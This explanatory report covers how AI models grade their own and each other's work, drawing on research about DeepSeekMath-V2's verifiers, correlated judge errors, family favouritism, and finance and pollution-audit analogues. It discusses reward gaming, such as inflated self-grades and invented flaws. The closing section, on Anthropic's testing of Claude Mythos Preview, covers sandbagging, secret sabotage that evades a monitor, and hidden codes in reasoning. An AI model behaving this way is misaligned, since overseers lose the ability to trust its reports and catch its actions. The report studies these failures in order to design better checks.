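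DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further by rewarding a model for grading itself accurately. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs, which usually have no final number to check. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

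Researchers trained a verifier, a model that grades proofs, on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors) or 1 (complete). The verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score. But it could still receive the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and reporting flaws that didn't exist. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

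The proof-writing model then received 76% of its reward for the quality of its proof and 24% for its self-assessment, with the verifier's score as the standard for both. If the meta-verifier finds no fault with a self-assessment that gives the right score, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
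| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Inflating a grade now lowers the model's reward, whereas in Africa and Ting's selfgrade condition it always raised the reward. The model can still gain by writing a flawed proof that the verifier accepts, but it can't gain just by giving a high grade to a proof that the verifier rejects.

Mathematicians judged the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results also relied on a lot of computation, with 64 initial proofs per problem and 64 checks of each, so they don't show how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed.

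As the model's proofs improve, their errors become harder to find, so the verifier has to improve too. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the mathematicians' scores with automatic labels. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any flaws it reported, since confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Spot checks showed these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if no run finds a real flaw, the system labels the proof correct, so a proof with an error the verifier always misses becomes an example of good work in the verifier's next round of training.

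## Is a second AI model an independent check?

A second model helps, but usually much less than it would if its mistakes had nothing to do with the first model's. Suppose two judge models each miss 10% of the faults in an agent's patches. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

Both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of faults that each judge misses, and ρ is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the judges miss exactly the same faults. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, the share that both judges miss is 0.01 + 0.054 = 0.064, or 6.4%. The second judge catches 36 of every 100 faults that the first misses, compared with 90 if their misses were unrelated.

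A third judge may add almost nothing. The correlation between pairs doesn't settle how often all three miss, so suppose that some faults fool every judge and that the judges miss the rest independently:

| Correlation | One judge misses | Two judges both miss | Three judges all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

In the last row, 6.25% of faults get past every judge, so a hundred more judges of the same kind would hardly help. If the misses overlapped differently, with the same correlation of 0.6 between each pair, the share that all three miss could be as low as 2.8%, still 28 times the share for unrelated misses. More judges also mean more false alarms. If each judge independently rejects 10% of good patches, and one rejection is enough to block a patch, three judges block 27% of good patches.

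Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for judges with different error rates:

Both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A developer shouldn't choose a second judge only because it differs from the first. If the first judge misses 10% of faults, a second that misses 5% lets 4.4% past both when the correlation between their misses is 0.6. A second judge that misses 20% lets 5.6% past both, even when the correlation is only 0.3.

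### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

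Some agreement beyond random chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and would attract people too. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a judge that would pick the same wrong option will approve it. After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 2 on HELM. These differences are small compared with the overall level of agreement. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

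Shared mistakes reduce the measured differences between the models being judged. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. A weak model gets 60 of those 80 right and the other 20 questions wrong, as the judge does. On 12 of those 20 it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, so it scores 72. A strong model gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80. It gets no credit for the ten it got right and the judge got wrong, but it gets credit for six mistakes it shares with the judge, so it scores 86. The two models differ by 30 points in real accuracy but by only 14 in the judge's scores. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models' answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

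They also simulated hiring by several firms. Each firm picked one of 20 models at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used the models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a bad fit for the job and rightly rejected, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on the next model to correct the mistake.

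Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this kind of similarity affects grades. They measured how alike two models are with:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Take two models that are each right on 70% of questions with four options. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, their similarity is 0.24 ÷ 0.48, or 0.5. (The full version uses the probabilities that models give to every option, not only their final choices.)

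Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. After the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. This pattern could arise without favouritism, because a judge that shares a model's misconceptions will mark its wrong answers as right. The correlation also doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, since Goel and colleagues could not make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

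Both teams found that errors become more alike as models become more accurate. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. The two teams drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so their results partly repeat each other, though Kim and colleagues also saw the trend on HELM and in ratings of résumés. Wrong answer keys could produce some of this trend, because two excellent models will give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

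### What nine judges are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation directly for a panel of models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of unrelated judges that would carry the same information:

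Effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. Five judges already give about 2.0, and an unlimited number would give 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these errors are differences of opinion, since the 100 people often disagreed with each other. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. They were worth 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

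A majority vote of the panel also failed to improve much on its best member:

| Task | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

This comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because a developer needs an answer key to find out which judge is best. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

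Using models from different developers helps only modestly. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same developer and 0.39 between two from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect, from the internal activity of 15 models, whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The results may differ for judges' written verdicts, since the classifiers measured internal activity.

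### Do judges favour their relatives?

A judge can also be unfair to unrelated models. Models tend to favour their own answers in some settings, and several experiments have tested whether they also favour answers from other models in the same family.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then grade all the answers, which trained people also rated. They modelled each judge's score as its general leniency, plus a multiple of the human score, plus possible bonuses for its own answers and for those of other models in its family. If people rate two answers equally but a GPT judge consistently scores the one from another GPT model higher, the difference is the family bonus. GPT and Claude judges gave a family bonus, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonus remained when the researchers replaced the human ratings with scores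 from models outside the family. The biases were small, but average scores mostly fell between 0.9 and 1, so a difference of 0.02 could change the order of two leading models.

Differences in answer quality can easily hide a judge's bias toward its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four. Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst, which helps explain why the Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers by 16 points over the other families', while the Yi judge seemed impartial. The researchers then compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. All four families received more support from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

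Familiarity may explain much of this. A judge gave tokens in its own family's text about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' text, and adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The judges were also unreliable, changing 55.4% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted those cases as ties, which may have hidden some favouritism.

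Shared training can lead models to favour each other's image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million scores that 12 models gave to their own and each other's captions, then adjusted for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality. Four models built on Qwen favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings. An older model, LLaVA-1.5, favoured two successors whose developers had reused parts of its training process. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, but outsiders can't tell why, because companies rarely publish everything they train on.

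Preference leakage is a less visible connection between two models, in which the judge produced training data for the model it grades. Suppose a company trains a small model on thousands of answers written by GPT, then asks GPT whether the small model beats a competitor's. The models have different names and owners, but the small one has learned to write like GPT. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges clearly favoured models that had learned from their data. The bias was stronger for smaller models and especially hard to detect on subjective questions. A developer who picks an outside judge therefore needs to know where the graded model's training data came from.

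One recent experiment found no advantage for a same-family judge. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) asked judges to pick the true description of a conversation from among closely matched false ones, all written by Qwen2.5-7B. When the judges could read the conversation, a larger Qwen model scored 0.988 and a DeepSeek model scored 0.999, where chance is 0.5. When they saw only a machine-written explanation of a model's internal activity, they scored 0.605 and 0.615. Using Qwen2.5-7B itself as the judge didn't help either.

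But this is a weak test of favouritism. Qwen wrote both the true description and the false ones, so a bias towards Qwen's writing couldn't favour either. The result suggests only that family bias does little harm when the same model wrote every candidate. The Llama and Mistral judges in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' experiment are better evidence that family bias isn't universal.

### What each kind of check removes

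The usual remedies differ in how well they deal with the three sources of error in a self-assessment:

| Check | Gain from a particular answer | Shared blind spots | Poor judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh conversation | Leaves it | Removes only what came from the conversation | Leaves it |
| Judge from another developer | Removes the producer's stake, but not that of whoever picks the judge | Reduces them somewhat | Depends on the judge |
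| Mixed panel | Dilutes any one judge's stake | Leaves most of them | Reduces random mistakes |
| Program or proof checker | Removes it | Removes them for whatever it checks | Removes it for whatever it checks |
| Human sample | Removes it if the people have no stake | Removes many of them | Depends on the people |

A fresh conversation can remove the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, and the reviewer no longer sees the assumptions that misled the author. But the reviewer is still the same model, so it keeps the author's misconceptions and any habit of inflating grades that it learned in training. This may be why fresh reviews still missed most of the planted errors in Song's experiment.

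Judging by paddo's logs, another developer's model can find many problems even if its errors are correlated with those of the model that wrote the output. However, the developer who wants a good result usually chooses the judge. If that developer tries five outside judges and publishes only the most favorable verdict, the developer's incentive biases the published result, even though none of the judges gains anything. An outside judge can also be worse at the task than the model it replaces.

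Panels work best against favouritism, because different judges have different favourites. Koyama and colleagues combined five captioning judges, with weights fitted to human ratings. One of the judges, InternVL2.5-8B, scored its own captions about three standard deviations above the average judge's score for them. The panel scored them only 0.34 standard deviations above that average, and it agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did alone. But a panel must be balanced. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a balanced panel and one in which a single judge shared a family with one of the candidates. Removing one family's judge from the balanced panel also changed up to 13.4% of outcomes, so favouritism probably explains only part of the 18.5%.

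A panel of judges can do little about blind spots its members share, because no way of counting votes recovers the right answer when most of the judges get it wrong. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy and estimating their error rates from their disagreements. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy unrelated judges would have achieved.

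Tests and proof checkers have no stake in the result and no bias toward arguments that resemble their own reasoning, but they can be set up to check the wrong thing. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a booking from 1 May to 3 May covers two days when the customer wants three. If the agent writes both the code and the test, both will contain the same mistake and the code will pass. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that every step follows, but not that the theorem is the one somebody wanted to prove. A developer can reduce this risk by having someone else write the tests from the customer's request before seeing the code.

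When no program can check an answer, a developer can still look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they share an error that can be detected without an answer key. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims both models had accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't expose an error when both models accept a false claim and reject its opposite, which is the more dangerous case.

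People make different mistakes from models, and people's mistakes seem less alike than models' mistakes do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels carry between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But human labels are far from perfect. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, two graduate-level researchers agreed on only 66.5% of comparisons. People also get tired, and a long patch may be harder for them to check than for a model.

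Cost is the main reason not to have people check everything, and AI judges can reduce it by only a limited amount. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. A developer who would need 400 human-checked patches without a judge would still need at least 200 with such a judge.

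The same sample can show how much a second judge adds. Suppose people find 100 faulty patches in a random sample, and each of two judges missed ten of them. If the misses were unrelated, we would expect both judges to have missed about one of the same patches. If both missed six, the correlation between their misses is about 0.56, and the second judge caught only four of the ten faults that the first missed. Ten misses are too few for a precise estimate, but they give the developer enough reason not to treat the second approval as independent.

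## Which outside checks have restrained self-valuation in finance?

The best evidence supports checks in which an outside authority chooses the checker and remeasures some of the reported figures. Some better-known safeguards, such as hiring a reputable auditor, have made less difference than one might expect. The evidence ranges from a randomised trial to comparisons between funds that chose their own safeguards, so some of these conclusions are much firmer than others.

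### What smooth returns indicate

Hedge funds own many assets that have no closing price, and researchers usually can't see how managers valued each one. Researchers instead check the monthly returns that funds report for signs that a fund has spread its gains and losses over several months.

Getmansky, Lo and Makarov developed a way to measure this. They treat a reported return as a weighted average of the fund's true returns in the current month and the months before it. Suppose a fund reports 70% of each month's true return straight away, 20% a month later and 10% the month after that. It earns 1% in every month except March, when it loses 10%:

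| | March | April | May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | −10% | 1% | 1% | −8% |
| Reported return | −6.7% | −1.2% | −0.1% | −8% |

By the end of May the fund has reported the whole loss (ignoring compounding). But an investor who leaves at the end of March receives too much, at the expense of those who stay. Smoothing also makes a fund look safer than it is. Cassar and Gerakos (2009), in *Hedge Funds*, applied these weights to 100 months of simulated returns. The average return hardly changed, but its variation from month to month fell by 27%. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return relative to risk, rose by 36%. Investors tend to put money into funds that score well on such measures.

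A simple sign of smoothing is serial correlation, the correlation between one month's return and the next. It averaged about 0.25 for the funds that Cassar and Gerakos studied and roughly zero for the S&P 500 over the same period.

Smooth returns don't prove manipulation. A fund that honestly uses an old price for a bond that rarely trades may report part of this month's loss next month. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know how each fund priced its holdings.

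### Who sets the prices and who adds them up

Cassar and Gerakos found this information in reports that investors had commissioned while deciding whether to invest. A specialist firm wrote the reports between 2003 and 2007, after visiting the funds and questioning their staff and service providers. The researchers matched the reports to the returns of 260 funds and classified each fund by the least objective source of prices it used:

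| Source of prices | Share of funds | Average serial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's own estimates | 16% | 0.33 |
| Quotes from dealers | 36% | 0.31 |
| Valuation models | 11% | 0.27 |
| Over-the-counter market prices | 5% | 0.17 |
| Exchange prices | 32% | 0.14 |

Some of this pattern reflects what the funds own, but when Cassar and Gerakos controlled for investment style, the number of holdings and how long funds kept them, the gap between the top and bottom rows shrank only from 0.19 to 0.14.

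Dealers' quotes come from outside the fund, yet funds that relied on them had returns almost as smooth as those of funds whose managers made their own estimates. One possible reason is that managers choose among the quotes. If three dealers value a bond at 88, 92 and 95, a manager who wants to report a smaller loss can use 95 and show a genuine quote to anyone who asks.

Funds that relied on dealers or on their managers' estimates also reported unusually few small monthly losses, much like the companies that Burgstahler and Dichev studied. Funds that used exchange prices, over-the-counter prices or models did not show this shortage. Infrequent trading can smooth returns, but there is no obvious reason it would turn small losses into small gains.

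Who priced the individual holdings also mattered. When the manager priced them alone, a month's report included about 73% of that month's true return on average, compared with 84% when the fund used at least one internal and one external pricer. This difference was smaller and less certain after controlling for the source of the prices.

Other safeguards made no measurable difference. Returns were about as smooth whether the manager or somebody else calculated and reported the fund's total value. They were also about as smooth whether or not the fund's auditor or administrator (the firm that handles its accounts and paperwork) ranked highly in an industry survey. Average serial correlation was 0.25 with a highly ranked auditor and 0.22 without one, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

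The result for reporting the total isn't surprising, because an administrator who adds up a manager's inflated prices gets an inflated total. Auditors examine the underlying figures to some extent, but they concentrate on the year-end accounts, while smoothing happens every month. Cassar and Gerakos cite work by Bollen and Pool in which the shortage of small losses disappeared in the three months before an audit, so audits may restrain managers for part of the year. All 260 funds had an auditor, so the comparison tests only the effect of the auditor's reputation and doesn't show what would happen without an audit.

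Investment style and portfolio characteristics explained 14.0% to 24.3% of the variation in smoothing, depending on the measure, and pricing controls explained a further 4.1% to 8.8%. The published version, *Hedge Funds* (2011), gives the same percentages. Cassar and Gerakos conclude that smooth returns come mainly from assets that are hard to trade.

However, this calculation attributes to style and portfolio everything that the two sets of factors explain jointly. If a fund buys assets that rarely trade and therefore lets its manager price them, the calculation attributes any resulting smoothness in returns to the assets. On their own, the pricing controls explain 15.2% to 17.3% of the variation. Even that may not be the effect of the controls, since a manager who intends to smooth returns can set up a fund with weak controls.

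### Directors or independent appraisers?

Studies of property and other company assets conflict on whether outside valuations are better. Australian companies could revalue their assets using either their directors' judgement or an independent appraisal. Barth and Clinch (1998), in *Revalued Financial, Tangible, and Intangible Assets*, found little difference in how closely the two kinds of valuation were related to share prices.

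Muller and Riedl (2002), in *External Monitoring of Property Appraisal Estimates and Information Asymmetry*, found that British property companies that used external appraisers had smaller bid-ask spreads than those that did not. The spread is the gap between the price at which dealers will buy a share and the price at which they will sell it, and dealers widen it when they fear that the other trader knows more than they do.

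Both results could be right. Directors know more about their company's assets than an appraiser does, but they also have more reason to exaggerate. If these effects roughly cancel, directors' valuations will follow share prices about as closely as independent ones, while dealers still worry about what the directors are hiding. In both countries, though, companies chose their own appraisers. A company with little to hide may be more willing to hire an outsider, and a company that wants a high valuation can look for a generous one, much as a hedge fund manager can shop for a quote.

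### What happened when hedge funds had to register

Changes in the law provide a better test, because they affect funds that would not have chosen the safeguard. In 2004, the SEC adopted a rule that required most American hedge fund advisers to register. The SEC could then inspect them, and they had to document how they calculated their returns, security by security. They also had to keep internal emails, appoint a compliance officer and disclose conflicts of interest. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress he doubted that the SEC's surveillance would detect irregularities. A court struck down the rule in 2006, and the Dodd-Frank Act later made registration compulsory again.

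*Mandatory Registration and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2013) compared 395 advisers that registered because of the rule with 627 that had registered earlier. It looked for patterns that other researchers had linked to misreporting, such as a shortage of small losses or unusually high returns in December, when many funds calculate their managers' performance fees. Honest funds will sometimes show one of these patterns by chance, so changes over time are more informative than the number of suspicious funds.

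Before the rule, 53.4% of the funds it later affected showed at least one suspicious pattern. Once the rule was pending, this share fell by 7.3 percentage points relative to funds that had already registered.

The change was greatest among funds whose advisers left the register as soon as they could:

| Period | Funds that later left, compared with funds registered before the rule |
|---|---|
| Before the rule | Suspicious patterns 11.9 points more common |
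| Under the rule | No significant difference |
| After the court decision | Suspicious patterns more common again |
| As Dodd-Frank approached | No significant difference |

Misreporting fell, rose and fell again, a pattern that a general improvement in hedge funds' honesty can't easily explain. Foreign funds that did not have to register showed no change in misreporting under the 2004 rule. Honigsberg (2019) studied the same regulatory changes and also found that misreporting fell at funds that had to register and rose at those that later withdrew their registration.

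The funds that left probably had the most to gain from avoiding oversight, so registration would have a smaller effect on a typical fund. It is also unclear which part of registration reduced misreporting, though inspections are a plausible candidate. In the year after the rule took effect, the SEC examined 321 hedge fund advisers, sent deficiency letters to 294 and uncovered 23 cases of fraud. Misreporting fell significantly among newly registered funds overseen by the SEC offices with the most hedge fund experience, but not among those overseen by other offices. However, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Better records, or investors' access to new disclosures, could also have made managers more careful.

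### Auditors whom the client cannot choose

The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits, where, as in company audits, the firm usually chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial covered 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat.

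The existing system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

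For about half the plants, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

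Near the end of the trial, the engineers also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, but only 41% of the engineers' measurements were within it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, much as company profits cluster just above zero. The auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers put 19% in that range.

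Across all the pollutants, the reforms removed most of the false reports:

| System | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, when remeasured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the reformed group. The change was therefore not simply due to better auditors joining the reformed system. The same firms reported more honestly when the plant could not dismiss them and someone might check their work.

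Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because other measurements at the same plants were also high.

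Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. More accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

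Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, because the pollution levels auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and something else may have changed at the same time.

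The reforms may also depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients even if someone checked a few readings. Random assignment alone would not help an auditor whose fee was too low to pay for measurements, and higher fees without checks might become extra profit.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Capital is costly, so banks usually prefer to hold less of it. The amount required depends on a loan's risk weight. At a basic requirement of 8%, a €10 million loan with a risk weight of 100% needs €800,000 of capital, and the same loan with a weight of 50% needs €400,000.

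There are good reasons to let banks estimate risk themselves. Older international rules gave almost every corporate loan a risk weight of 100%, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a sound company as for a loan to a struggling one. Because struggling companies pay more interest, this encouraged banks to lend to them. Banks also know much more about their borrowers than a regulator does. From 2007, the Basel II rules therefore let banks use their own models, including estimates of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year.

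Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined the results in Germany, where 45 large banks adopted the new approach. They moved their loans to it in stages, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, two banks could therefore lend to the same company and estimate the same chance of default, but only one bank's estimate would affect its capital requirement.

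Banks' default estimates were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates determined their capital requirements. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the estimates used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. If the banks had used actual default rates, their capital requirement for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher.

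The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them than on loans that had not yet moved to the new approach. Banks that were short of capital also made lower estimates than other banks, even for the same company in the same year.

Supervisors approved a bank's model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years, and banks had to test their models against outcomes every year. But some banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which made the models hard to supervise.

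The timing of the errors suggests how banks could have satisfied the supervisors and still reported too little risk. Estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when those loans moved to the new approach. But in 2010, the models underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before.

Suppose a loan officer hears that a company is about to lose its largest customer, which its published accounts don't yet show. Once a worse risk estimate means the bank must hold more capital, the officer has a reason to leave this out. A supervisor who examines the model may find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is the information the bank chose not to enter. Selection could also explain part of the errors, since banks started with the models that had performed best, and a model that looks unusually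 good on past data will often do worse later. But selection is a less convincing explanation for why banks with more to gain reported lower risks.

Internal models still have some value. At the same banks, estimates that did not affect capital requirements lacked the same downward bias. The banks that adopted the new approach also increased their lending most to companies with low estimated risk, as regulators had intended, but those were the companies whose risk the banks underestimated most. Behn and colleagues did not try to calculate whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

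The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded in 2017 by agreeing on an output floor. Under this rule, a bank's total risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets multiplied by their risk weights) can't fall below 72.5% of the figure that the standard approach would give. Suppose that figure is €100 billion for each of three banks:

| Figure from the bank's own models | Figure that counts | Capital at 8% |
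|---|---|---|
| €85 billion | €85 billion | €6.8 billion |
| €60 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |
| €40 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |

The bank in the last row gains nothing from reporting €40 billion instead of €60 billion. A regulator can therefore limit the benefit of an optimistic estimate without proving it wrong. But the first bank can still hold less capital by lowering its estimate. A bank whose loans really are very safe must also hold more capital than their risk justifies, which gives it some of the old incentive to make riskier loans.

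Behn and colleagues argue that their findings support limits of this kind. Little direct evidence exists yet about the output floor itself, because the Basel timetable phases it in between 2023 and 2028 and some countries started later.

### Which features have the strongest evidence?

The features below are in order of how good the evidence is that they restrain self-valuation, which is not necessarily the order of how much they achieve:

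| Feature of the check | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| An authority assigns and pays the auditor, then remeasures a random sample | A randomised trial in which false reports fell by about 80% |
| A regulator can inspect the firm and its records | Misreporting fell and rose as registration rules came and went |
| Prices come from an active market | Less smoothing among otherwise similar hedge funds |
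| An outsider values individual assets | Somewhat less smoothing, but mixed results for appraisers |
| A rule limits the benefit of an optimistic estimate | Clear in theory, with few results so far |
| A supervisor approves the method | German banks' approved models still underestimated defaults |
| The auditor is reputable, or an outsider adds up the total | No measurable difference in hedge funds' smoothing |

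How well supervisors' approval restrained banks is open to dispute, because Behn and colleagues could not observe what banks would have reported with unapproved models. Approval may have prevented worse estimates.

Random remeasurement also shows how far the reports are from the truth, just as checking a sample of a model's grades does. In Gujarat, plants had submitted audits for more than a decade before the trial, and everyone involved suspected that the reports were unreliable. The engineers measured how inaccurate they were by visiting the plants and taking new readings.

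## How do AI developers use their own models to certify new ones?

Developers use existing models to search and grade much of the evidence about a new one, but their staff decide whether to release it. Outside evaluators check some of that evidence, usually on terms agreed with the developer. Anthropic's 2026 documents show how this works.

A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. If the company releases a model significantly more capable than those covered by the latest report, it must explain how the new model changes the analysis.

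### Claude's part in testing Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes at least four jobs that Claude models did:

| Job | Model | What could reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the new model's behaviour in an automated audit | Claude models | Staff reports, measurements of the model's internal activity, outside tests |
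| Look for deliberate underperformance in 1,000 test transcripts | Sonnet 4.6 | A researcher read the cases it flagged |
| Watch for secret sabotage | Opus 4.6 | Researchers had assigned the sabotage themselves |
| Reword the model's reasoning to remove any hidden code | Sonnet 4 | Scores on a maths benchmark |

The sabotage test, SHADE-Arena, gives the clearest measure of a Claude judge's mistakes. Researchers told a model to do an ordinary task and secretly complete a harmful one, while a monitor built on Opus 4.6 looked for anything suspicious. In the most realistic setting, Mythos Preview completed the harmful task undetected in about 4% to 5% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 did so in 0% to 3%. The researchers had assigned the harmful tasks, so they knew when the monitor had missed one.

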